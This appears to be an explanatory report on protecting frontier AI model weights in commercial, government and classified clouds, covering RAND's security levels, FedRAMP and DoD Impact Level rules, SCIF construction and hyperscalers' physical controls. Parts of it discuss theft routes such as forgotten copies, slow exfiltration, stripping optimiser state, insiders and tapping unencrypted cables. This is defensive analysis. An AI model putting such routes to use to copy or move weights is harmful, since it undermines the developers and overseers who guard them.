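# Data-Centre Security for AI Model Weights in Commercial and Government Clouds

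## What are model weights, and which clouds are being compared?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. They encode nearly all of the network's abilities and are stored as ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model. Data-centre security for weights therefore mostly means preventing copying, and it covers the buildings, networks, staff who administer the machines, encryption keys and hardware.

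Most developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) train and serve them in commercial data centres. Many of these belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on a global scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies also run isolated clouds for US government work, some of it Top Secret. The government clouds suggest what a hyperscaler could do to protect weights if a customer required it and paid for it.

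### Weights and checkpoints

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two terabytes at two bytes each, and about one terabyte at one byte each. One terabyte fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. An attacker who limited the transfer to ten megabits per second, hoping it would pass for background traffic, would need about nine days.

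In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argued that the weights' size helps the defender, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a design document. It argued for guarding the weights first because they are far more expensive to produce than to run. Producing them takes data, research and a great deal of computing; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief needs chips, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that a thief can also remove the safety training.

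A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves so that it can resume after a crash. With most training methods, it also contains optimiser state, which consists of running averages for every parameter. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, this state makes up most of the file, and training cannot restart properly without it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 12 bytes per parameter for the Allen Institute for AI's training software, so a trillion-parameter checkpoint would be about 12 terabytes. *TierCheck* (2026) gives 14 bytes, including two for a half-precision working copy of the weights.

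The extra size offers limited protection, because a thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimiser state and round each remaining weight to one byte. This reduces 12 terabytes to one, with some loss of quality. Taking the whole file would also let the thief continue training from where the developer left off.

### Where the copies lie

A model passes through many machines between the start of training and its first use by a paying customer, and someone could copy it from any of them.

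1. During training the weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The software cuts a large model into pieces; Tao and colleagues spread 1.2 trillion parameters over 512 GPUs. An intruder on a single chip gets a fragment, while one who controls the training job can collect the whole.
2. Ordinary server memory, next to the accelerators, often holds another copy when the accelerators run short of room. Checkpoints also pass through it on their way to disk.
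3. Checkpoints land on drives inside the servers and then, usually, in object storage, the cloud service that keeps files and hands them out over the network. A long run writes many checkpoints, and every one contains a full set of weights.
4. Backups and replicas multiply those files. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports replication both to other data centres in the same region and to other regions, so one stored file can exist in buildings far apart.
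5. Researchers load the trained model to test it and adapt it. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to pull them back into data centres.
6. Serving needs a complete copy for every group of chips that answers users. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has about 1.5 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each. Training scatters a model across a hall; serving can put all of it in one box.
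7. Some customers run the model on their own premises, and from then on its safety depends on another organisation's guards and administrators.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, combines training and serving. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a small example at the software company Snowflake, which used one training server and three inference servers (the machines that run the model) to train an open model of 125 billion parameters. The training server kept its main copy in ordinary memory, and six inference engines each held their own copy in accelerator memory, so about seven copies were live at once. The checkpoint for resuming training took up 923 gigabytes on local drives, compared with roughly 225 gigabytes for the serving weights. The engines received updated weights over the network as training advanced, and one round took 22.4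 minutes on average. A frontier developer does the same with far more machines. Large transfers of weights inside the data centre are therefore normal, and an alarm that fires on every one would be useless there, so it is better to monitor the boundary with the outside world.

*CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of scrambling weights in GPU memory, argues that serving exposes a model more than training does because it runs on rented chips in shared data centres in many places, and the files stay unchanged across millions of requests. The paper is promoting a serving-time defence, but its argument looks right simply from the number of copies and locations involved. Weights on the training side are still at risk. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route, and notes that a thief can take weights from a forgotten copy even when security is otherwise comprehensive.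 Even at its second level of protection, RAND asks developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

### Commercial, government and classified regions

A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as a unit. Commercial regions are open to any paying customer, so rival firms, hobbyists and AI developers may all rent machines in the same region.

Government regions hold unclassified but sensitive data, and are more like commercial regions with stricter staffing than like secret facilities. Amazon says the first, AWS GovCloud (US-West), launched in 2011. According to AWS's documentation, GovCloud is physically separate from other regions, has its own isolated network and sign-in system, and allows only vetted US citizens to be administrators. It has FedRAMP High, the strictest US civilian authorisation for unclassified cloud data. But its access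 points can be reached from the public internet, though only GovCloud customers can use them, and every GovCloud account is linked to an ordinary AWS account for billing.

Classified regions have no connection to the internet and are authorised to hold Secret or Top Secret data. Amazon opened its first, Top Secret-East, in 2014, and AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud (one with no link to outside networks) accredited for classified work. A Secret region followed in 2017. AWS later added a second Top Secret region more than 1,000 miles from the first, and in October 2025 it announced a second Secret region, Secret-West (AWS, 2025). In mid-2026 the company opened Secret-West to cleared defence contractors and other eligible organisations, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*. Private firms can therefore rent space in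 a classified region if they hold clearances and do national security work. Amazon also plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across GovCloud and its classified regions, and construction is due to start in 2026.

Microsoft offers the same three tiers. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reported that Microsoft's government clouds have their own data centres, US-citizen staff and network fibre. Azure Government Secret has three regions over 500 miles apart. Microsoft staffs them with cleared US citizens and connects them directly to the government's classified networks. The Top Secret version became generally available in August 2021. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* describes air-gapped regions with more than 60 services at launch, in facilities accredited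 to ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence.

Google took a different approach and built a portable product. Palmer, in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, announced that Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, an air-gapped system, was authorised for Top Secret and Secret work for the intelligence agencies and Top Secret work for the Defense Department. SiliconANGLE (April 2024) described it as a miniature Google Cloud that organisations can install in their private data centres. In May 2025 the product gained Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's authorisation for data up to Secret. It can run in Google's own buildings or at forward military sites, according to Palmer (2025) in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*. The product complicates the contrast between commercial and government clouds, because a private organisation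 can buy a disconnected cloud even though no commercial region is disconnected.

Oracle followed Amazon in September 2020, when it announced its National Security Regions for Secret and Top Secret data (Oracle, 2020). Washington Technology's *Oracle’s Cloud Can Now Host Select Top Secret Defense Data* (2022) reported that these air-gapped regions were authorised for Top Secret work, at that point only for Air Force data.

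Sovereign clouds outside the United States mostly address different concerns, namely where data is stored and who operates the machines. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article by an AWS technologist, lists data residency, operational independence and compliance with EU rules. Japan's planned air-gapped cloud would be closer to an American classified region. Oracle is the front-runner to build it, according to *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

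### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether any of these clouds is secure enough depends on who is attacking. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

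| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3 |
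| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" all or most of its attackers. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

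The levels refer directly to the clouds. SL1 includes the data centres of cloud providers, SL4 requires compliance with FedRAMP High, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence. But each of these is one entry in a list of dozens, and the levels are cumulative, so we can't conclude that commercial regions reach SL1, government regions SL4 and classified regions SL5. SL5, for example, also requires eight independent layers of security and tight limits on who may supply the software and hardware. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, since an administrator who has been bribed can get past physical barriers.

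The scale is still the common vocabulary in 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions and extends them to research ideas. That paper and the scale both come from RAND, so the scale's use elsewhere is better evidence. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people named after the top level. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. No developer had published figures that would confirm this.

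### Four verdicts on a practice

A security practice counts as *standard* when the provider applies it to every commercial customer without being asked. The evidence for this can be the provider's own documentation or, preferably, an outside auditor's report. A practice counts as *optional* when commercial customers get it only if they buy it or switch it on. The difference matters because an optional practice doesn't protect the weights of a developer who hasn't enabled it.

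*Government-only* practices appear in accounts of government or classified regions, and commercial regions offer no equivalent. GovCloud's rule on vetted US citizens is a plausible example, since AWS lists it among the differences from its standard regions. *In neither* covers measures that security researchers have called for but no public account describes in either kind of cloud. One candidate is RAND's proposal for a sealed device that would work like a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant box that uses encryption keys without releasing them) but have an interface built for AI models.

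Hyperscalers differ, so a practice can be standard at one and optional at another. The verdicts are least certain for classified regions, because their operators publish little about them. Some practices that look absent from both clouds may well exist in those regions, so the list of government-only measures is probably too short.

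## What do audits and government authorisations require of each cloud?

Hyperscalers let few outsiders into their data centres, so most of the public evidence about them comes from audits. Audits and authorisations range from certificates that an ordinary software company might hold to an intelligence agency's permission to process Top Secret data. To move up a level, a provider reuses the assessment from the level below and adds controls, which are specific requirements such as a deadline for cancelling a departing employee's access. From FedRAMP upward, nearly all the controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue published by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Separate rules govern who may share the hardware and the building, and these probably matter more for model weights.

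AWS's web page *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* lists the company's ordinary US regions at Impact Level 2, GovCloud at levels 2, 4 and 5, and its Secret Region at level 6. Microsoft's regions follow much the same pattern, except at FedRAMP High.

| Step | Who assesses and who signs | Regions that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | An accounting firm; an accredited certification body | Commercial regions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
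| FedRAMP Moderate | An independent assessor, then FedRAMP and each agency that uses the cloud | AWS US East and West |
| FedRAMP High | The same | AWS GovCloud, Azure Government, and the ordinary US regions of Azure and Google Cloud |
| IL4 and IL5 | An independent assessor, then the Defense Department | AWS GovCloud, Azure Government |
| IL6 | The same, plus the agency that clears contractors' facilities | AWS Secret Region, Azure Government Secret, Google Distributed Cloud |
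| Top Secret | Officials of the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department | AWS Top Secret regions, Azure Government Top Secret, Google Distributed Cloud, Oracle's National Security Regions |

### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and the firm assesses those controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report, which large customers usually ask for, also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

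ISO 27001 is an international standard for a management system, the process an organisation uses to identify its security risks, choose measures against them and check that staff follow those measures. A certification body audits the process, issues a certificate valid for three years and returns every year to audit it again. The 2022 edition lists 93 reference controls, and an organisation may leave out any of them if it can justify doing so.

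Both are standard in commercial regions. A provider that passes them probably has access reviews and an incident plan. But each provider sets many of the requirements it is judged against, so two companies can pass with very different rules about who may access a production server.

### FedRAMP Moderate and High

FedRAMP narrows that freedom by prescribing a baseline. Under Rev5, the long-standing version of the programme, the provider hires an assessor to test the cloud against 323 controls at Moderate or 410 at High. Some controls are also stricter at High, which allows one hour to cancel a departing employee's access where Moderate allows four, according to Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024), an explainer by one of these assessors. High also requires systems to fail into a known state and to warn staff before audit-log storage runs out,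 which matters because an intruder may try to work while nothing is being recorded.

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces "authorization" with "certification" and the three impact levels with Classes A to D. Moderate is now Class C and High is Class D. FedRAMP relabelled its public listings on 4 May 2026, but RAND's scale and the Defense Department's January 2025 rules still use the older names.

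Providers now set most of the control values that FedRAMP used to set, so two Class D clouds may differ more than two High clouds did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a 15-minute deadline for reporting a serious incident in a system in Class D, the top class, where the old rule allowed an hour. However, the rule covers only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If someone stole a private developer's weights from a Class D region without touching federal data, the provider would apparently not have to report the theft under this rule.

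FedRAMP High doesn't require a separate government cloud. Microsoft holds the authorisation for its ordinary US Azure regions as well as for Azure Government. Google also holds it for ordinary US regions, where it uses software to isolate government workloads. Only Amazon reserves it for a separate region, GovCloud. The authorisation alone therefore doesn't distinguish a government cloud from a commercial one, and a developer can meet the FedRAMP High item on RAND's SL4 list without leaving a commercial region.

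### Impact Levels 4 and 5

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) decides which clouds the US military may use. Its rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A cloud with FedRAMP Moderate qualifies automatically for IL2, which covers public and other low-sensitivity data. (There is no IL1 or IL3 because DISA folded them into levels 2 and 4, as Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, explains.)

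At IL4 and above, a part of the Defense Department must sponsor the cloud. The independent assessor tests the additional controls, DISA staff review the findings, and a DISA official signs a provisional authorisation for that particular service. Each military customer must then authorise the system it builds on that service.

Many of the additions come from CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction for national security systems, which include those for intelligence and military command. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the instruction uses the NIST catalogue but rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and it has overlays, which are sets of extra controls for particular kinds of data. IL4 requires moderate confidentiality and integrity, while IL5 and IL6 require high levels of both. Customers settle availability in their contracts.

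IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as sensitive material that agencies must protect by law. IL4 workloads can run in a public cloud if the provider proves that its virtual separation stops one customer on a shared machine from reaching another's data, and monitors for attempts to do so. Schellman lists the controls that DISA adds to FedRAMP's, including processing under US jurisdiction, customer control of encryption keys, and citizenship rules for staff.

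IL5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems. Schellman estimates that the Defense Department may add about 178 further controls and settings for those systems. DISA's wording on separation at IL5 is inconsistent. One passage permits logical separation from other unclassified clouds. A later one requires physical separation from all tenants outside the federal government and limits IL5 to government-only clouds, with a note that the section was under review with the National Security Agency (NSA). The later passage is more specific, so it is probably the one to follow.

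A second gap concerns the management plane, the controllers and networks that start, configure and update the servers. Before granting IL4 or IL5, DISA considers how far a cloud's management systems are integrated with the provider's corporate network or its general commercial cloud, but it sets no specific rule. An intruder who breaks into the corporate network might reach customers' machines through that connection. An unclassified government region may be well protected against this, but its authorisation doesn't guarantee any particular design.

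### Impact Level 6

For Secret data, the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide, Version 1 Release 2, sets these rules on tenants and location:

- The cloud must be a Defense Department private or community cloud, or a federal government community cloud. It may stand on or off the Department's premises.
- Its infrastructure must be dedicated, and must stand in facilities approved for classified processing and rated at or above the highest classification of the data inside.
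- It must form a Secret enclave, "a closed self-contained environment" that contains only the service's own processing, storage and management planes.
- Several organisations may run Secret work in it. Virtual or logical separation is sufficient between Defense Department and other federal tenants, and is the minimum between any two tenants' systems.
- Tenants outside the federal government, including the public and state and local governments, must be physically separate.
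- As at the lower levels, the data must remain under exclusive US legal jurisdiction. Off the Department's own premises, that means the 50 states, the District of Columbia and outlying US areas, unless the responsible official authorises another place. Bases abroad may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country.

The Department has since revised its guidance. AWS cites a Release 3, and Knox Systems cites a later edition, Version 1 Release 6, dated December 2025. The companion rules for military customers, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), came out in a new version in August 2025. Knox's description of IL6 (dedicated infrastructure, classified facilities, classified networks only) fits the January rules, but it is a vendor's summary and the exact wording may have changed.

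IL6 is the lowest level at which DISA counts the building towards separation. At lower levels it considers only the infrastructure, which it defines as the servers, storage, networks and management systems, so an IL5 cloud could share a hall with commercial machines. IL6 also requires the management plane to be inside the enclave, while IL4 and IL5 leave its location open.

The software changes much less. DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, and Microsoft says Azure Government Secret shares the principles and architecture of commercial Azure. A flaw in the commercial code may well exist in the Secret copy too, though an attacker would find it much harder to reach there. Inside the enclave, federal tenants can still share machines, separated only by software.

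The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears contractors' facilities, joins DISA in validating the assessment of an IL6 cloud off military premises. The agency can grant the facility clearance only under a government contract, so a provider can't build an IL6 region before it has a government customer. Schellman reports that in 2024 the Defense Department also gained the right to run its own penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, where previously it watched the provider's chosen assessor run them. Of the requirements added at higher levels, this comes closest to testing a cloud against a real attacker.

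Microsoft advertises high confidentiality and high integrity as the best possible IL6 rating and says Azure Government Secret was the first to receive it. Its page still describes an older rule under which moderate ratings were enough. DISA's January 2025 guide made high the baseline and gave existing IL5 and IL6 clouds until the end of 2025 to meet the new requirements.

These rules mostly exclude commercial AI developers. DISA's list of IL6 customers covers military and federal bodies, and contractors who operate Secret systems for the Department. With approval, some contractors may also keep their own Secret defence information there. A model that a company trains to sell to the public is neither a Secret system run for the Department nor Secret defence information, however valuable its weights are, so the company would need a rule change or a government contract covering the work.

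### Top Secret

DISA's guide covers classification levels only up to Secret and refers customers who need a higher level to the intelligence community. The governing rule there is Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008. Under it, each agency appoints officials who weigh a system's risks and decide whether to accept them, and agencies are expected to reuse one another's assessments where they can. CNSSI 1253 again supplies the controls, and the rooms that house the systems must meet the ICD 705 construction rules.

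It is harder to say what this adds to IL6. ICD 503 is a process for accepting risk and, unlike DISA's rules, has no public requirements on tenants and location. Two Top Secret regions might differ considerably without any outsider knowing. Outsiders also can't use public information to compare these regions with Secret regions control by control.

### Where the standards fall short for AI

The control catalogues that auditors use predate large AI training clusters. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, examines how well they fit a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. It covers SOC 2, ISO 27001, NIST's SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, NIST's frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It concludes that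 these standards work in the settings they were written for, which do not include AI training.

The Foundation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints or their integrity. This gap looks fairly easy to narrow because a checkpoint is a file, and a developer can apply the strictest existing controls to the systems that store it, as the Foundation recommends.

The networks between accelerators are a harder problem. Ordinary data-centre security inspects traffic entering and leaving the data centre and divides the interior into segments. A training cluster moves enormous volumes of data between its own chips, and the accelerator network has no place for a device to inspect or block that traffic. Corporate IT monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume. The equipment would need new features to fix this, so relabelling assets is not enough.

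The Foundation warned that one compromise of the management plane can spread across a whole cluster. It recommended treating the plane as the most sensitive network on the site, isolating it, monitoring it where possible, and keeping tight control over the small controllers built into each server. It also noted that standards outside classified settings rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leakage.

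The Foundation compared documents and did not test any data centre, so its findings don't show that model weights are easy to steal from a certified site. The findings may also understate the problem for rented clouds, because the analysis considered a single-tenant site, which has no other customers and no outside owner. It also excluded inference, where most of the live copies of a model are.

Government clouds have much of the same gap because FedRAMP High and the Impact Levels draw on SP 800-53. IL6 helps protect the management plane by enclosing it, and classified sites may have emanation controls. Neither measure covers inspection inside the accelerator network, although the closed enclave makes it harder to get stolen data out.

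The Foundation's proposed remedy is an overlay: start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and spell out what they mean for a training cluster. NIST is working along similar lines. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. Their work, numbered SP 800-239, is an initial public draft, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. It divides the computing environment into four zones:

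- The computing zone holds the accelerators and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data and models on several layers of disk and object storage. It often takes in data from outside systems and may share models with external parties.
- The access zone is where users and administrators connect from other networks and prove who they are. Guo and Tomlinson give it a much larger role than it has in a supercomputer.
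- The management zone is where administrators configure the machines, storage, networks and accounts, and monitor them.

A weight thief could reach the outside world through the storage and access zones, and could control the other three zones through the management zone. The threats in the draft include attacks on the firmware that starts servers and on the firmware in the controllers that manage them remotely.

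Guo and Tomlinson leave out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST plans to cover in a related project. That is a large omission for model weights, since RAND's scale accounts for both insiders and suppliers. Even in final form, the guidance would be voluntary for private companies, including AI developers, and by law it can't apply to national security systems, such as classified cloud regions, unless the officials in charge of them expressly approve.

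### What an authorisation proves

An authorisation shows that an assessor checked a list of controls and that an official accepted the remaining risk. DISA calls its authorisation "an acknowledgement of risk". FedRAMP dropped the word "authorization" partly because too many people, inside and outside government, took it to mean that the whole federal government had accepted the risk.

A certified cloud can also have known weaknesses. FedRAMP used to require a dated plan for fixing each one. In 2026 it replaced the plans with a list of accepted weaknesses, explaining that providers had "mostly used" the plans to tolerate problems for long periods. Listing the weaknesses is more candid, but a customer would have to read the list to learn which ones a certified cloud still has.

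These assessments also don't estimate how well a cloud would resist a particular attacker. An assessor can confirm that a provider cancels departing employees' access within an hour, but a state team at RAND's OC4 level might recruit an employee who stays. A penetration test comes closer to measuring resistance, but one that finds nothing is weak evidence that the cloud would withstand a team with secret techniques and far more time.

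A provider's authorisation does not cover the parts of the system that the customer controls. When a customer rents basic computing and storage, DISA's boundary covers the provider's network, storage, machines and the software that divides those machines. The customer is responsible for its operating systems, applications and user accounts. A military customer needs an official to approve that part, but an AI developer with a purely commercial product does not. The provider's FedRAMP High authorisation does not stop such a developer from letting too many of its staff read a checkpoint.

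Outsiders can check less at higher authorisation levels. AWS lets its partners download a FedRAMP security package, but directs customers to an account executive for the Secret Region's list of services. Microsoft refers requests for Azure Government Secret's IL6 authorisation letter to DISA. The assessments behind such letters are mostly secret, as are nearly all the files on Top Secret regions. The public therefore knows about classified clouds largely from government requirements and vendors' advertising. Comparing those requirements with the documented practice of commercial regions somewhat favours the classified clouds, because requirements describe how a cloud should be run.

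## How are the buildings protected, and who may enter them?

Someone standing next to a server can try things that a remote attacker cannot, such as pulling out a drive, plugging in a device or tapping a cable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each put several barriers between the street and the rack, and publish descriptions of them. The descriptions are partly marketing, although auditors check some of the measures. For classified sites, the main public evidence is the government's own rules.

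### From the fence to the rack

Microsoft surrounds its data centres with tall steel and concrete fences, uses bollards to stop vehicles, and sends everyone through one guarded access point. Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* lists an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guard patrols at all hours. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* is less definite, mentioning guards, fencing and intrusion detection "depending on the location". Eleven years ago, Fortune (2015) reported that AWS sites had an outer fence either built to stop a vehicle or backed by concrete barriers.

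People need permission for each part of the site. AWS employees applying for access must give a business reason and name the layer of the building they need to enter. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, this access ends when the approved time runs out, or automatically when Amazon's personnel system closes the employee's record. Microsoft also sets time limits, and it reviews its access list every quarter. After visiting a Google data centre, Wong explained that a badge that opens the second layer will not open the third (*One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, 2020).

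All three companies require more than a badge. Microsoft adds biometrics, and Google scans irises. AWS requires multi-factor authentication at every server-room door but doesn't list biometrics among the factors. Some Google doors are also circle locks, tubular doorways that admit one person at a time so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. AWS uses alarms instead, which catch an intruder who is already inside. Staff must badge out as well as in, and the doors alert a security centre if someone skips either step.

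Microsoft points cameras at the front and back of every rack on the server floor, and screens everyone with a full-body metal detector on the way in and out. Google uses metal detectors too. AWS films the entrances to its server rooms but mentions neither metal detection nor cameras on individual racks. For weights, the check on the way out matters most, but a detector might miss a one-terabyte memory card, which is about the size of a fingernail. Microsoft keeps its video for at least 90 days in most places, so the footage of a theft may be gone if the theft is discovered later than that.

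The last barrier is the machine itself. Google (2024) removes or disables exposed ports, so a technician can't plug in a memory stick, and locks down the remaining ports in firmware. Sensors report events such as an opened case. If a rack-door alarm and a case alarm go off together, Google's systems can wipe sensitive data, isolate the rack from the network and move its work elsewhere. Google concludes that an intruder who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". That seems too strong, because it depends on the sensors detecting the attack and the wipe finishing before the intruder can copy the data, and Google cites no outside test of either. Google installs secure rack enclosures only "in certain scenarios", while Microsoft lists locked racks among its general measures.

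Physical barriers also protect some traffic that isn't encrypted. Google encrypts traffic between workloads in its cloud, but exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside a data centre's physical barriers (Google, 2024). Large training jobs seem likely to qualify, though Google doesn't say whether they are exempt. If they are, someone who tapped a cable on the server floor could read the data passing through it.

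### What happens to old disks

A drive that held a checkpoint still holds it after the developer's contract ends, unless someone erases or destroys the drive. AWS keeps storage media in its data centres until staff have destroyed them or sanitised them by the methods in NIST's SP 800-88, the usual US guidance on making data unrecoverable. Google erases encrypted drives in several steps, with two independent checks. If a drive fails this process, Google shreds it on site. ServeTheHome reported that Google staff pass drives into the shredding room through a two-way locker, so only the people who work in that room can reach them.

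Microsoft also follows SP 800-88 but is less strict about where equipment is destroyed. According to Microsoft, some classes of equipment must be destroyed on site, while approved contractors can destroy others. Two data-centre staff supervise any media that leave the secure space, and authorised people then stay with the media until they are destroyed. All three companies therefore erase or destroy disks as standard, but not all of them shred every disk on site. This difference probably matters little for the security of weights if the drive was encrypted and the thief has no key.

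### Leased buildings and smaller clouds

These protections are less certain when the cloud company doesn't own the building. The landlord's guards and electricians need to get in, and other tenants may have machines next door. Google hosts some of its servers in other companies' data centres and says it applies the same regulatory standards there. It adds its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors, which work independently of the landlord's. Microsoft describes the layers of security at data centres "managed by Microsoft", so it is unclear which of them apply in buildings that someone else manages.

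Smaller AI clouds, some of which rent their data halls, seem to publish less detail than the hyperscalers. A developer who hosts weights with one would have to ask who hires the guards, who approves visitors and who keeps the video. A SOC 2 report may not answer these questions, because the auditor can leave out the landlord's controls and rely on a separate report on the landlord. The practices described here as standard are therefore those at the hyperscalers' own sites, and a smaller cloud may or may not match them.

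### Which rules apply to which classified site

Under Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires intelligence agencies to process, store, use and discuss all sensitive compartmented information in an accredited facility, called a SCIF. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that the government restricts to people who have both a clearance and approval for a particular source or programme.

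Secret data alone does not trigger that rule. In June 2026 the Defense Department updated its checklist for areas with equipment on SIPRNet, its Secret network. According to the copy in STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), unattended equipment may be kept under guard or in an approved safe, a vault, a secure room, an open storage area or a SCIF. For contractors, including the hyperscalers, DCSA, the agency that clears their facilities, approves open storage areas under a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117 (DCSA, 2022).

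The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) calls these open storage areas the most common kind of secure room. They have reinforced walls, heavy doors, complex locks and alarms, and contractors use them for ordinary classified work such as designing military hardware. A Secret cloud region can therefore comply with the rules without meeting ICD 705. A Top Secret region needs a SCIF if it holds compartmented intelligence, as regions built for the intelligence agencies do. Amazon and Microsoft may build their Secret regions to ICD 705 anyway, but neither has said so publicly.

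### Inside a SCIF

The current rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that adapts ICD 705 for AI developers, summarizes them. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure, with no gaps around ducts, pipes and power lines, and the walls must muffle speech. Sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the interior.

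When an alarm goes off, guards have 5 minutes to respond if the room is accredited for open storage and 15 minutes if it is accredited for closed storage. Open storage means leaving compartmented material out when nobody is there, and closed storage means locking it in approved safes. Running servers can't be locked in safes, so a data centre would presumably need open storage. ODNI's *ICS 705-1* allows longer response times in both cases, as well as lighter construction, for sites inside the United States with other layers of security around the room. A fenced hyperscale campus with its own guards looks like a good candidate. AWS and Microsoft respond to alarms at all hours, but neither publishes a time limit.

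An accrediting official and the site's security manager assess the threats to each proposed SCIF, and the official may then accept a substitute for a standard or ask for more than the standard requires. The same applies to prefabricated rooms and containers, and the Center warns buyers that products advertised as meeting SCIF standards may not pass. The official should see the security plans before anyone designs the building or orders materials. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, a briefing by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, puts planning, construction and accreditation at 12 to 24 months or longer, so an AI developer couldn't move its weights into a new SCIF at short notice.

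A private developer would also need a government official to sponsor the accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues would instead let the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the room. Any developer could then use ICD 705 construction, but the company would be assessing its own room.

The clearest difference from a commercial hall is in the rules on phones and other wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues allow no wireless equipment. The Center's specification includes a procedure for approving some portable devices according to risk. Microsoft allows phones in its production rooms but forbids taking photos or plugging a phone into equipment. This seems to conflict with its statement that only approved devices reach the data-centre floor. A phone can take photos, transmit data and store it, so Microsoft's rule relies heavily on people obeying it.

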